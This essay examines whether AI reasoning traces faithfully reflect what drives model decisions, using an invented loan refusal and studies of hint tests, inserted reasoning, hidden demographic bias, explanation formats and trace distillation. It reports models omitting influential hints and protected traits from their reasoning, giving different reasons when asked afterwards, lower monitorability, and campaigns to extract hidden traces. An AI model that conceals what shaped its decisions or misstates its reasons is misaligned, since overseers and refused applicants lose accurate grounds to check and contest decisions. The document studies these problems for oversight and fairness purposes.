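Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions and the model switches to the hinted option on 20 of them. If 5 of those 20 traces acknowledge the hint, the faithfulness rate is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. The other 80 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint changed the answer. Some switches may be due to chance. If 4 of the 20 were, the hint caused only 16, and the rate is closer to 5 ÷ 16, or 31%.

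In April 2025, Anthropic reported how often models that used a planted hint to answer a quiz question mentioned it in their reasoning traces. Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% and 19%, respectively. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Anthropic acknowledged that quizzes with planted hints are unlike real tasks, and that the questions were not hard enough to force the models to rely on their traces.

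Both models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 openly released models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did little to predict it.

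This large apparent improvement is only weak evidence that newer models are more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the same study, almost twice what Anthropic had found for the same model. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint, and that the hosted version of the model may have changed.

The measured rate depends heavily on how the traces are judged. Young's main figures come from a single language model that read the traces. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), existing measures of faithfulness are only proxies, because there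 is no gold standard when the model's real reasoning is unknown. These tests show that models often omit factors that changed their answers, but don't establish a general rate.

The share of hints acknowledged in traces also varied by type. It was 79.4% for hints that mentioned unauthorised access, 53.9% for those that cited a professor, and 35.5% for those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. A credit file is more likely to contain something like the last type, such as a note that the lender refused the same person last year.

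Young also compared traces with the final answers that users see. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender that writes its refusal letter from the agent's final answer may leave out information that was in the trace.

There is less evidence about the strongest current models, because developers such as OpenAI withhold their full traces. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well an overseer can use traces to detect things such as misconduct. It differs from a faithfulness rate, but the decrease gives no reason to expect more complete traces from newer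 models.

### When the model needs the trace

One defence of traces is that hint tests use questions the model could answer without one, so it may choose an answer first and then write a trace to fit. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that an overseer can rely on a trace much more when the model needs the trace to reach its answer.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on a task where the models did need their traces. In the main experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions. The researchers deleted one fact from a patient's description, such as the patient's sex, sampled many traces with and without it, and compared how often the model gave the right diagnosis. They then calculated the smallest share of correct diagnoses that must have depended on that fact:

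Minimum share = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

If the model is right in 50% of runs when the description includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, the patient's sex influenced at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%, of the correct runs that included it. The real share could be higher, because the patient's sex may also have influenced some runs that would have been right without it.

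The actual minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical detail about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The traces almost never listed either as a factor. The researchers counted only cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a trace, so it could not have chosen the diagnosis first and then written a trace to justify it.

In a further test, the researchers let the model write its trace without knowing the patient's sex, and added this information only after the model had settled on an answer. This had only about 7% of the usual effect. The patient's sex must therefore have influenced the answer mainly by shaping the trace, even though the trace didn't give it as a reason. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for much larger ones.

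Emmons and colleagues seem to be partly right, though. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark that often changed the choice. One remark was that an airline's parent company had underpaid its workers. Another model read the traces for signs that the remark had mattered and found them in 12% of the changed choices. When the researchers split the remark into a chain of facts that the reasoning model had to connect, the share rose to 51%.

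This suggests that the trace in the invented case is better evidence about the letter than about the postcode. To doubt the letter, the agent had to compare an address with the company register and consider why they differed, and it would probably have written some of that down. A postcode can influence the model without those steps.

### Inserting reasoning into a trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added text to the trace itself, whereas the hint test adds something to the question. They gave three open models 50 requests for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included one particular item in each list, for example Albert Einstein among the scientists.

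The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace that gave a reason to leave that item out, as though the model had written it. Some reasons were extreme, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Others were more plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The researchers compared 15,000 normal answers with 30,000 produced after an insertion, and asked 30,000 follow-up questions about why the model had not mentioned the item.

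| Model | Still listed the item (extreme reason / plausible reason) | Later acknowledged the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Without an insertion, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time. The large drop with an insertion shows that the content of a trace can change the answer, but not that the trace includes everything that affected the answer. For example, a sentence about late payments might affect a refusal while the postcode also affects it without being mentioned.

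The inserted reason appeared in the trace, but when asked follow-up questions, the models usually gave a different reason, for example that they had wanted scientists from a range of fields. This is a problem with later explanations, not with traces. If the invented lender's software asked the agent afterwards why it had refused the loan and sent the reply to the applicant, the applicant might get a less accurate account than the one in the trace.

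The percentages in the last column may be somewhat too low. An answer counted as an acknowledgement only if the model repeated the inserted reason and presented it as its own, which excluded vaguer admissions. The researchers also seem to have asked the follow-up question after every insertion, even when the item was still on the list. With plausible reasons, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item 44% of the time, so it had no omission to explain in those cases. But kept items can't explain why Qwen3-8B acknowledged extreme reasons in only 1% of cases, because it nearly always followed those reasons.

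### Protected traits in decisions about people

Several studies have tested decisions about people, which are closer to loan refusals than quizzes and lists are. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in details signalling race or gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and this worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

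The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, changed its decision depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender. Neither appeared in any of the reasoning. Models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college over those from comparable, mostly white colleges. A college can therefore be a clue to ethnicity, like the postcode in the loan case.

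*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of seven models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. A language model proposed traits that might matter, and the researchers created two versions of each application that differed in one trait. If a trait makes no difference, the number of applications approved only in the first version should be about the same as the number approved only in the second. When the two numbers clearly differed, the researchers checked how often the models cited the trait as a reason in the cases where the decision changed. They called the trait an unverbalised bias if it was cited in no more than 30% of those cases.

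In 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which is roughly 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one, saying that good credit outweighed the debt-to-income ratio, and refused the other, calling the same ratio decisive, which would look like an ordinary reason to someone who saw only the refusal.

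Models differ in how much they mention applicants' demographics. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on them, sometimes noting that they were irrelevant to lending. The tests are also imperfect, because changing a name or a sentence can alter more than the intended trait. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed traits because the altered applications did not isolate them well enough.

A lender also cannot assume it knows which groups its model favours. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that 29 models tended to favour female and Black job candidates and to penalise disabled ones. But in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B tended to disfavour mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods.

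Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details can make its trace less informative without removing the bias. When Duzan and Stickland had models rate job candidates, irrelevant details shifted the ratings, and a model reading the traces detected this in 46% of the biased cases. After the researchers told the rating models to concentrate on the proper criteria, some details still shifted the ratings, but the model reading the traces detected only 9% of these cases. In some of the traces it missed, the rating model had discussed the detail and explicitly dismissed it. A lender that adds "ignore the neighbourhood" to its prompt might therefore get traces that show less sign of bias while its agent still treats applicants differently by postcode.

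### The reasons judges give

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war-crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether someone who supplied an army could be guilty of aiding its crimes without specifically directing his help towards them. Some judges read a precedent for upholding the conviction, and others read one for overturning it. Some also read about a defendant who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about one who mocked the tribunal.

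The defendant's attitude had no legal relevance to the appeal, but the judges tended to side with the sympathetic defendant, and on average they gave the precedent little weight. Their written reasons discussed law and policy and did not mention sympathy. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so this is suggestive evidence about judges in general. Researchers use hint tests to look for a similar pattern in language models, where something changes the decision but the stated reasons omit it.

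*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's attitude, as law students had done in an earlier repetition, and other language models mostly behaved the same way. Posner and Saran do not conclude that it was a better judge. It did better if judges should apply the law as written, but some people think good judges should depart from the rules when following them would lead to a bad result.

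The experiment also doesn't show that language models are immune to irrelevant factors in general. The models in the hiring tests responded to a candidate's apparent race even after being told not to.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Critics of strict demands on AI can point out that courts publish judges' reasons and rely on them in later cases, even though nobody can prove that those reasons describe what moved the judge. If a lender had to prove that its agent's trace was faithful, while a loan officer only had to write a sensible letter, the lender might go back to loan officers whose letters were no more faithful. Applicants would gain nothing, and could be worse off if the officers were more biased than the agent.

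A common reply is that one model can make far more decisions than one person. A biased loan officer affects only the applications they review, but a lender's AI agent may handle every application, and other lenders may use the same model. Arcuschin and colleagues note that a shift of 3 to 5 percentage points could affect tens of thousands of decisions once companies use these models widely.

Another argument for a higher standard is that people have some idea of what sways other people. A lawyer reading a judgment knows to ask whether sympathy influenced the judge. It is less obvious that a reader should ask whether a model reacted to the name of an alumni club, or to how formally the applicant wrote, which Arcuschin and colleagues found could affect loan decisions. A judge also risks embarrassment or worse for giving false reasons, and a model does not face that risk.

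The most convincing argument for asking more of machines is that they are easier to test. Spamann and Klöhn could not give a judge the same appeal twice with a different defendant, because the judge would have remembered it. They had to compare different judges, so they could not tell whether sympathy had changed any particular judge's mind. But a lender can run its agent on the same file a thousand times, and unless the agent remembers earlier runs, they won't affect its later decisions.

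It therefore seems reasonable to treat a trace like a loan officer's letter, as a set of reasons that may or may not be the real ones, but to require the lender to test its agent in ways that nobody could test a loan officer. The lender couldn't cite a trace as proof that its agent had ignored something, but nobody would have to prove that a trace was complete.

### Testing whether the postcode mattered

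If the lender reruns the invented application with a different postcode, it has to change the postcode everywhere in the file, including the credit report. Otherwise the agent might detect the mismatch and treat the application as a possible forgery.

Suppose the agent refuses the loan in 700 of 1,000 runs with the real postcode and in 490 of 1,000 runs with a postcode from a low-default area. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, the postcode made the difference in at least (700 − 490) ÷ 700, or 30%, of the refusals with the real postcode. This would be strong evidence that the agent uses postcodes, but it would not show that the postcode decided this applicant's refusal, since nobody could tell whether that refusal was one of the 30%. Bürger and colleagues likewise say that their own results describe many responses together and can't show what decided any single one.

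Smaller effects are easy to miss with only 100 runs of each version. Most of the loan biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found were below 5 percentage points, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Trivial changes in wording can also alter a model's decisions, so the lender should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the house number, to see how much the refusal rate varies anyway.

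The lender would also want to know why the postcode mattered. If it compared two postcodes with the same default rate but different ethnic makeup and the refusal rates still differed, default rates could not explain the gap. If the lender runs an open model on its own machines, it could also examine the model's internal activity. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in such activity that correlated with race and gender. When they neutralised these patterns, the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that the patterns helped cause the bias.

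The trace alone could not show that the postcode made no difference. In all 63 cases where race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning mentioned neither, so a trace that omits the postcode is very weak evidence that it had no effect. A trace that dismissed the postcode would not be much stronger evidence, because some models in Duzan and Stickland's tests dismissed details that still shifted their ratings.

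The remark about a high-default area doesn't prove that the postcode affected the decision either. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by listing every fact as influential. But the remark gives the applicant, or a regulator, a good reason to ask for the test.

The applicant can't run the test because they have no access to the agent. The lender can run it only if it has kept the file, the prompt and the exact version of the model. If the developer has replaced the model by the time the applicant complains, the lender can test only the new one, which may treat postcodes differently.

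## What people can do with the reasons they are given

An explanation of a decision might help someone understand it, judge how much to trust the system, challenge the outcome or make a better application next time. Most experiments on AI reasoning measure trust, and their participants are users who choose whether to accept an AI system's answer. The results therefore apply only partly to someone who has been refused a loan, who has no such choice.

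### Trusting answers that may be wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument another model wrote afterwards in support of the answer, and arguments both for and against the answer.

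| What the group saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall | Rated the explanation helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

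Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The conclusion seems too strong for traces. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw a trace accepted right answers more often and wrong answers about as often. The groups were also small, so a difference of four percentage points in the third column amounts to about four judgments.

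These results do not support withholding explanations either. In the group without explanations, 47.3% of the answers that participants accepted were wrong, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Participants rated the one-sided argument highest for helping them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. A lender therefore can't show that its refusal letters are good by asking customers whether they found them helpful.

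Seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people most in rejecting wrong ones. A refusal letter could similarly include what counted in the applicant's favour, such as an income that covers the instalments. The applicant might then see that the decision was close.

People also struggle to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each of whether the conduct in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had removed an important step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. When the explanation contained a contradiction, 69.0% of readers reported an error, and 66.3% did when it contained an invented detail, but only 39.4% did when a step was missing. When the explanation was unaltered, 15.5% reported an error. Confident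 wording made readers less likely to report errors, but it barely changed how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

These readers had both the picture and the text, so they could in principle work out what was missing. The loan applicant can't compare the summary with the trace behind it, so they would probably find the missing postcode even harder to notice.

### Knowing something the AI does not

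The applicant knows that the employer has moved offices, but the agent does not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how reading an AI system's reasoning affects people's use of this kind of private knowledge.

In the experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and assessed 40 candidates each. They made a first decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a final decision. They earned money for correct decisions at both stages. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same ratings of each candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told the participants that the AI did not have this rating.

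Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI on 77.3% of the later candidates. Those who saw a short version of its reasoning agreed on 81.3%, and those who saw a long version on 81.7%. The extra rating improved decisions in all three groups, but less for people who saw reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points with no reasoning, 16.2 with the short version, and 15.0 with the long one.

The effect is real but modest, and part of it may come from the first 20 candidates, where reasoning slightly improved people's decisions and so left less room for a later gain. Still, neither shortening the reasoning nor having people make up their own minds first removed the problem.

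### From users to affected persons

None of the participants in these three experiments was the subject of the decision. They could accept or reject the AI's answer, and a wrong choice cost them at most 25 cents. The loan applicant, by contrast, has already been refused and may badly need the money.

A refused applicant could read the reasons more critically than participants in an experiment do. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people who disagreed with the verdict were somewhat more likely to report errors, and a refused applicant usually disagrees with the refusal. Applicants also know their own history better than any participant knew the history of an invented job candidate. But a fluent explanation might persuade them that a wrong refusal was right, and then they would never complain. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

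The results apply more directly to the lender's staff. If the applicant complains and sends proof of the employer's move, the employee who reviews the complaint is a user and knows something the agent did not. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an employee who reads the agent's reasoning may give the proof too little weight. But an employee who doesn't read it may not realise that the address was the problem. The lender could tell the employee which fact is in dispute and leave out the agent's argument.

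### Planning the next application

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, put participants in a position closer to the applicant's. Participants played career counsellors helping students reapply for internships after a refusal. Each student had a rating from zero to five stars in four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added a star. Counsellors aimed to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student was struggling to pay rent.

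The refusal letter contained either one counterfactual, which gave a set of ratings that would have been enough to get the internship, or reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills. The first experiment analysed the choices of 100 participants, whose students got the internship in 78.5% of cases with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, which is no real difference.

The formats differed more in how long the plans took. The software that wrote the explanations did not know when the college offered each course. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.08 with reason codes. When it didn't, they took 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes, because most people given a counterfactual followed it even though a faster route existed. Yet 74% of participants said they preferred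 counterfactuals. In a later experiment with 102 people, giving two counterfactuals increased the success rate, but the plans still took longer than with reason codes when the timetable was unfavourable.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly notes, based on earlier studies, that people tend to find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of factors, but that a counterfactual may be worse than a list if it doesn't fit the person's needs. In the loan case, "twelve months in your current job" is good advice for someone with a permanent contract, but useless to someone whose contract ends in three months.

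An explanation can also tell a person what would have changed a decision without telling them how to achieve it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, caution against treating such counterfactuals as recommended actions, and argue for working out what a person's actions would cause. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have got them the loan. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, and the lender refuses them again because they have only just started it.

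### True reasons that do not help

An applicant can also receive a correct reason, act on it and still be refused. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough to exclude it. The open model Gemma-4-12B gave only the excess assets as the reason. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

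Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. The study scored 141,750 explanations that 20 language models gave for refusals under seven sets of rules, three for public benefits and four for access to computer systems. Under six of the seven, when several separate reasons applied, an explanation that cited only one correct reason was almost never recourse-valid.

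For refusals of this kind, 23% to 70% of the smaller open models' explanations were recourse-valid, depending on the model. The five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 92% to 99%, but their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more separate reasons. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule that caused the refusal, raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90% by 14 to 61 percentage points.

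Recourse validity is a generous measure, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even a change it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also had three small models tell people exactly what to change. Following that advice as written reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases.

Checking whether the reasons are true does not show whether they give recourse. When Arunkumar asked language models to rate the correctness of the reasons, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two marks, and these marks hardly distinguished explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't. GPT-6 Luna, a strong model, did far better when asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved. Given one explanation that gave recourse and one that didn't, it would rate the first higher about 97% of the time.

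The study used synthetic applications, and nobody tried to act on the explanations, so the results don't show how often real applicants get such useless advice. But the problem follows from the rules themselves, as the loan case shows.

### "And", "or" and the number of reasons

Let L mean that the applicant has had a late payment in the past two years, and J that they have been in their job for less than twelve months. The invented lender's policy refuses the loan only if both are true:

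Refuse = L and J

The applicant can get the loan by changing either fact. Now suppose that the lender had a stricter policy, under which either fact is enough for a refusal:

Refuse = L or J

Approve = (not L) and (not J)

Suppose the applicant's more recent late payment was four months ago, so it will stop counting in 20 months, and they will reach twelve months in the job five months from now. Under the "and" policy, they can successfully reapply in five months because changing either one is enough, but under the "or" policy they have to change both, which takes 20 months.

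The "or" lender's notice could truthfully mention only the job or only the late payments, but either version could lead to a second refusal. An applicant told only about the job waits five months, reapplies and is refused, because the late payments still count for another 15 months. An applicant told only about the late payments may wait the full 20 months but change jobs in the meantime, not knowing that this matters.

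Arunkumar's general result is that a notice gives recourse only if it includes at least one changeable fact from every separate ground for refusal. A ground is a set of facts that together are enough for a refusal, but would not be enough if any one were removed. The table adds a third fact, D, that the applicant's debts are too high.

| The lender refuses if | Separate grounds | The least a notice must include |
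| --- | --- | --- |
| L and J | One: L with J | L or J |
| L or J | Two: L; J | L and J |
| (L and J) or D | Two: L with J; D | D, and either L or J |
| Any one of five facts is true | Five | All five |

The minimum needed for recourse is not always enough to be useful. Under the "and" policy, a notice that cited only the late payments would give the applicant recourse, but they would wait 20 months when five would do. The notice should therefore list both facts and explain how they combine. Ordinary reason codes don't show how the facts combine. "Delinquent credit obligations" and "length of employment" look the same under either policy, so the applicant can't tell whether to fix one or both.

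The official advice on Regulation B is to list no more than four reasons, which causes no difficulty when a lender has two grounds for refusal. But Arunkumar points out that a lender with five could follow the advice, give four true reasons and leave the applicant with no way to succeed. The advice works poorly where a lender has several separate cut-offs. It makes more sense for a traditional credit score, where points add up and a gain on one factor can make up for a weakness on another. The internship experiments also worked this way, which may partly explain why a short list of skills was enough for most participants.

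An applicant who gets a long list of reasons may not know where to start. The lender could begin with any ground that was enough by itself for a refusal and leave out factors that only lowered the score slightly. If it still wants to list only four, it should at least say that other grounds apply.

Applicants can't change some facts about themselves. In Arunkumar's three benefit systems, once the rules treated facts such as citizenship as fixed, 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons left the applicant nothing to change. These are shares of all possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants. Applicants in that position need to know that reapplying is pointless so that they can challenge the decision or look elsewhere.

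### What a challenge requires

Someone who wants to challenge a refusal needs different information from someone who wants to reapply. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts in European data protection law about a hypothetical refused loan. They collected nine questionnaires, in which the experts took the role of the bank's legal consultant, and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

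Each expert saw a chart of the factors that mattered most across all applications, and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three were a chart of how much each factor had contributed, a table of two counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and one to approval. The experts mostly found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One could not see how to use the chart for all applications to argue that a customer was creditworthy.

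The experts were divided about counterfactuals. A customer could use them to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. One expert thought they would be "great to make a customer happy" but did not see how they helped anyone assess discrimination. This is close to Metikoš's worry about a "procedural sedative". In two of the interviews, experts argued that a customer also needs a justification. An account of how the model reached its result does not explain why the bank thinks the result is lawful, which is what the customer and the bank would argue about.

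State and colleagues recommend plain text alongside charts, general information combined with details of the individual case, the reasons behind the decision, and a short explanation that lets people ask for more. Whether the model had been right about the customer made no clear difference to the experts. That seems sensible, because a customer who is refused doesn't yet know whether the refusal was a mistake.

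The views of nine lawyers can't show what ordinary borrowers understand, and none of the lawyers saw a reasoning trace. The invented trace would give them the text they asked for, but not the justification. In the trace, the policy "wants twelve" months in the job, but no reason is given for why it should.

### Explanations that reach patients through a doctor

In medicine, patients often get the explanation from the clinician who uses the AI system. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and highlights part of the scan. When the patient asks why the software rated the nodule as probably cancer, the radiologist can't explain.

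The doctor may not understand the software's output, may have no time to discuss it with the patient, or may already have deferred to it. In a study of mammogram readings that Ankolekar cites, wrong AI suggestions led even experienced radiologists towards wrong diagnoses. A patient may then mistake the software's conclusion for the doctor's independent opinion.

Patients may struggle to understand an explanation. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and many highly educated people struggle with probabilities. Ankolekar argues that more technical detail is unlikely to help, because overloaded patients tend to leave the decision to the doctor. A full reasoning trace could easily overload patients in the same way, especially if it ran to many pages.

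Ankolekar would instead tell patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could check after the appointment whether patients can answer these questions. This is a better test than whether patients liked the explanation, because helpfulness ratings tracked good judgment poorly in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

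### Comparing the formats

The table compares what the loan applicant could do with each of the sample texts in the invented case.

| Format | Correct a mistake | Challenge the refusal | Plan the next application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | Explain the new address, because the trace mentions the mismatch | Ask for a test of the postcode's effect | Learn about the twelve-month rule, but not which points were decisive |
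| Reasoning summary | Ask which document contained an inconsistency | Very little, because it omits the postcode | Very little, because it gives no thresholds |
| Reason codes | Send better proof of employment | Dispute the listed facts | Work on the listed facts, without knowing whether one is enough |
| Counterfactual explanation | Nothing, because it does not mention the letter | Complain if the lender refuses again after twelve months | Aim for a clear target, if it suits their circumstances |

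The summary is the weakest of the four here, although a more detailed one could be much better. The trace is the most useful for a challenge, if the applicant reads it as a source of questions and not as proof of what decided the case. For planning, a few sentences written for that purpose would be better than any of the four. Under the "or" policy, a letter might read: "We refused your application because you made a late payment in the past two years and have been in your job for less than twelve months. Either reason alone was enough. We also could not match the address on your employer's letter to the company register. If your employer has moved, please send us proof."

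Before sending this letter, the lender could change only those facts in the file and run the agent again several times. If the agent still often refused the loan, the letter would have left out a reason for refusal, and the postcode would be an obvious one to test next.

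## Why developers hide reasoning traces from competitors

The lender in the invented case could write a better refusal letter if it had the agent's trace. If the lender rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI, it probably gets a summary at most. Developers withhold full traces partly because competitors could use them to train rival models.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, explained the technique to US senators in April. As Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out, it is often legitimate. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash. The process has three steps:

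1. Collect questions, for example from a public set of mathematics problems.
2. Send them to the stronger model (the teacher) and save what it writes.
3. Train the weaker model (the student) to write the same text when it gets the same question.

In the third step, a program goes through the saved text token by token and measures how badly the student predicted it:

Loss = the sum of −log(the probability the student gave to each token)

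With natural logarithms, a token the student gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the loss, while a token it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training reduces the loss, so it changes the student most where the student would have written something else.

A reasoning trace gives a competitor's model every step to imitate, while a bare answer such as "−1/3" contains only a few tokens and doesn't show how to reach it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measured the difference by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on DeepSeek-R1's responses to 10,000 questions. R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. On problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, Qwen scored 28.3% before training, 43.7% after training on traces and answers, and 21.6% after training on answers alone.

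The benefit of training on traces depends on the student model and the task. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 16.6% to 23.8% on the exam problems but fell from 13.1% to 9.8% on a programming test. Neither student came close to R1's 87.1% on the exam problems.

### What developers show

OpenAI hid the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, when it announced the model in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Monitoring has little to do with competitors. OpenAI wanted to avoid training the traces to follow company policy, and did not want users to see the unfiltered result. It acknowledged that hiding traces had disadvantages and said it tried to compensate by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

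DeepSeek, by contrast, showed users R1's whole reasoning trace in January 2025. According to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, this was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers. Anthropic also showed full traces for a time.

Anthropic and Google have since switched to showing summaries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says Gemini's traces are typically summarised before they reach users. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces for businesses returned only a short summary. A lender can still get full traces by choosing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, though it may be weaker.

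The summaries can be poor. Claude's hidden traces were about five times as long as the summaries Anthropic displayed. One summary of a mathematics solution contained no mathematics because it covered only the end of the trace, which was about how to format the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces* suggests that summaries are poor because a weaker model is summarising a stronger one.

### The accusations of 2026

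In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

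Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy it in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models through "new, obfuscated methods".

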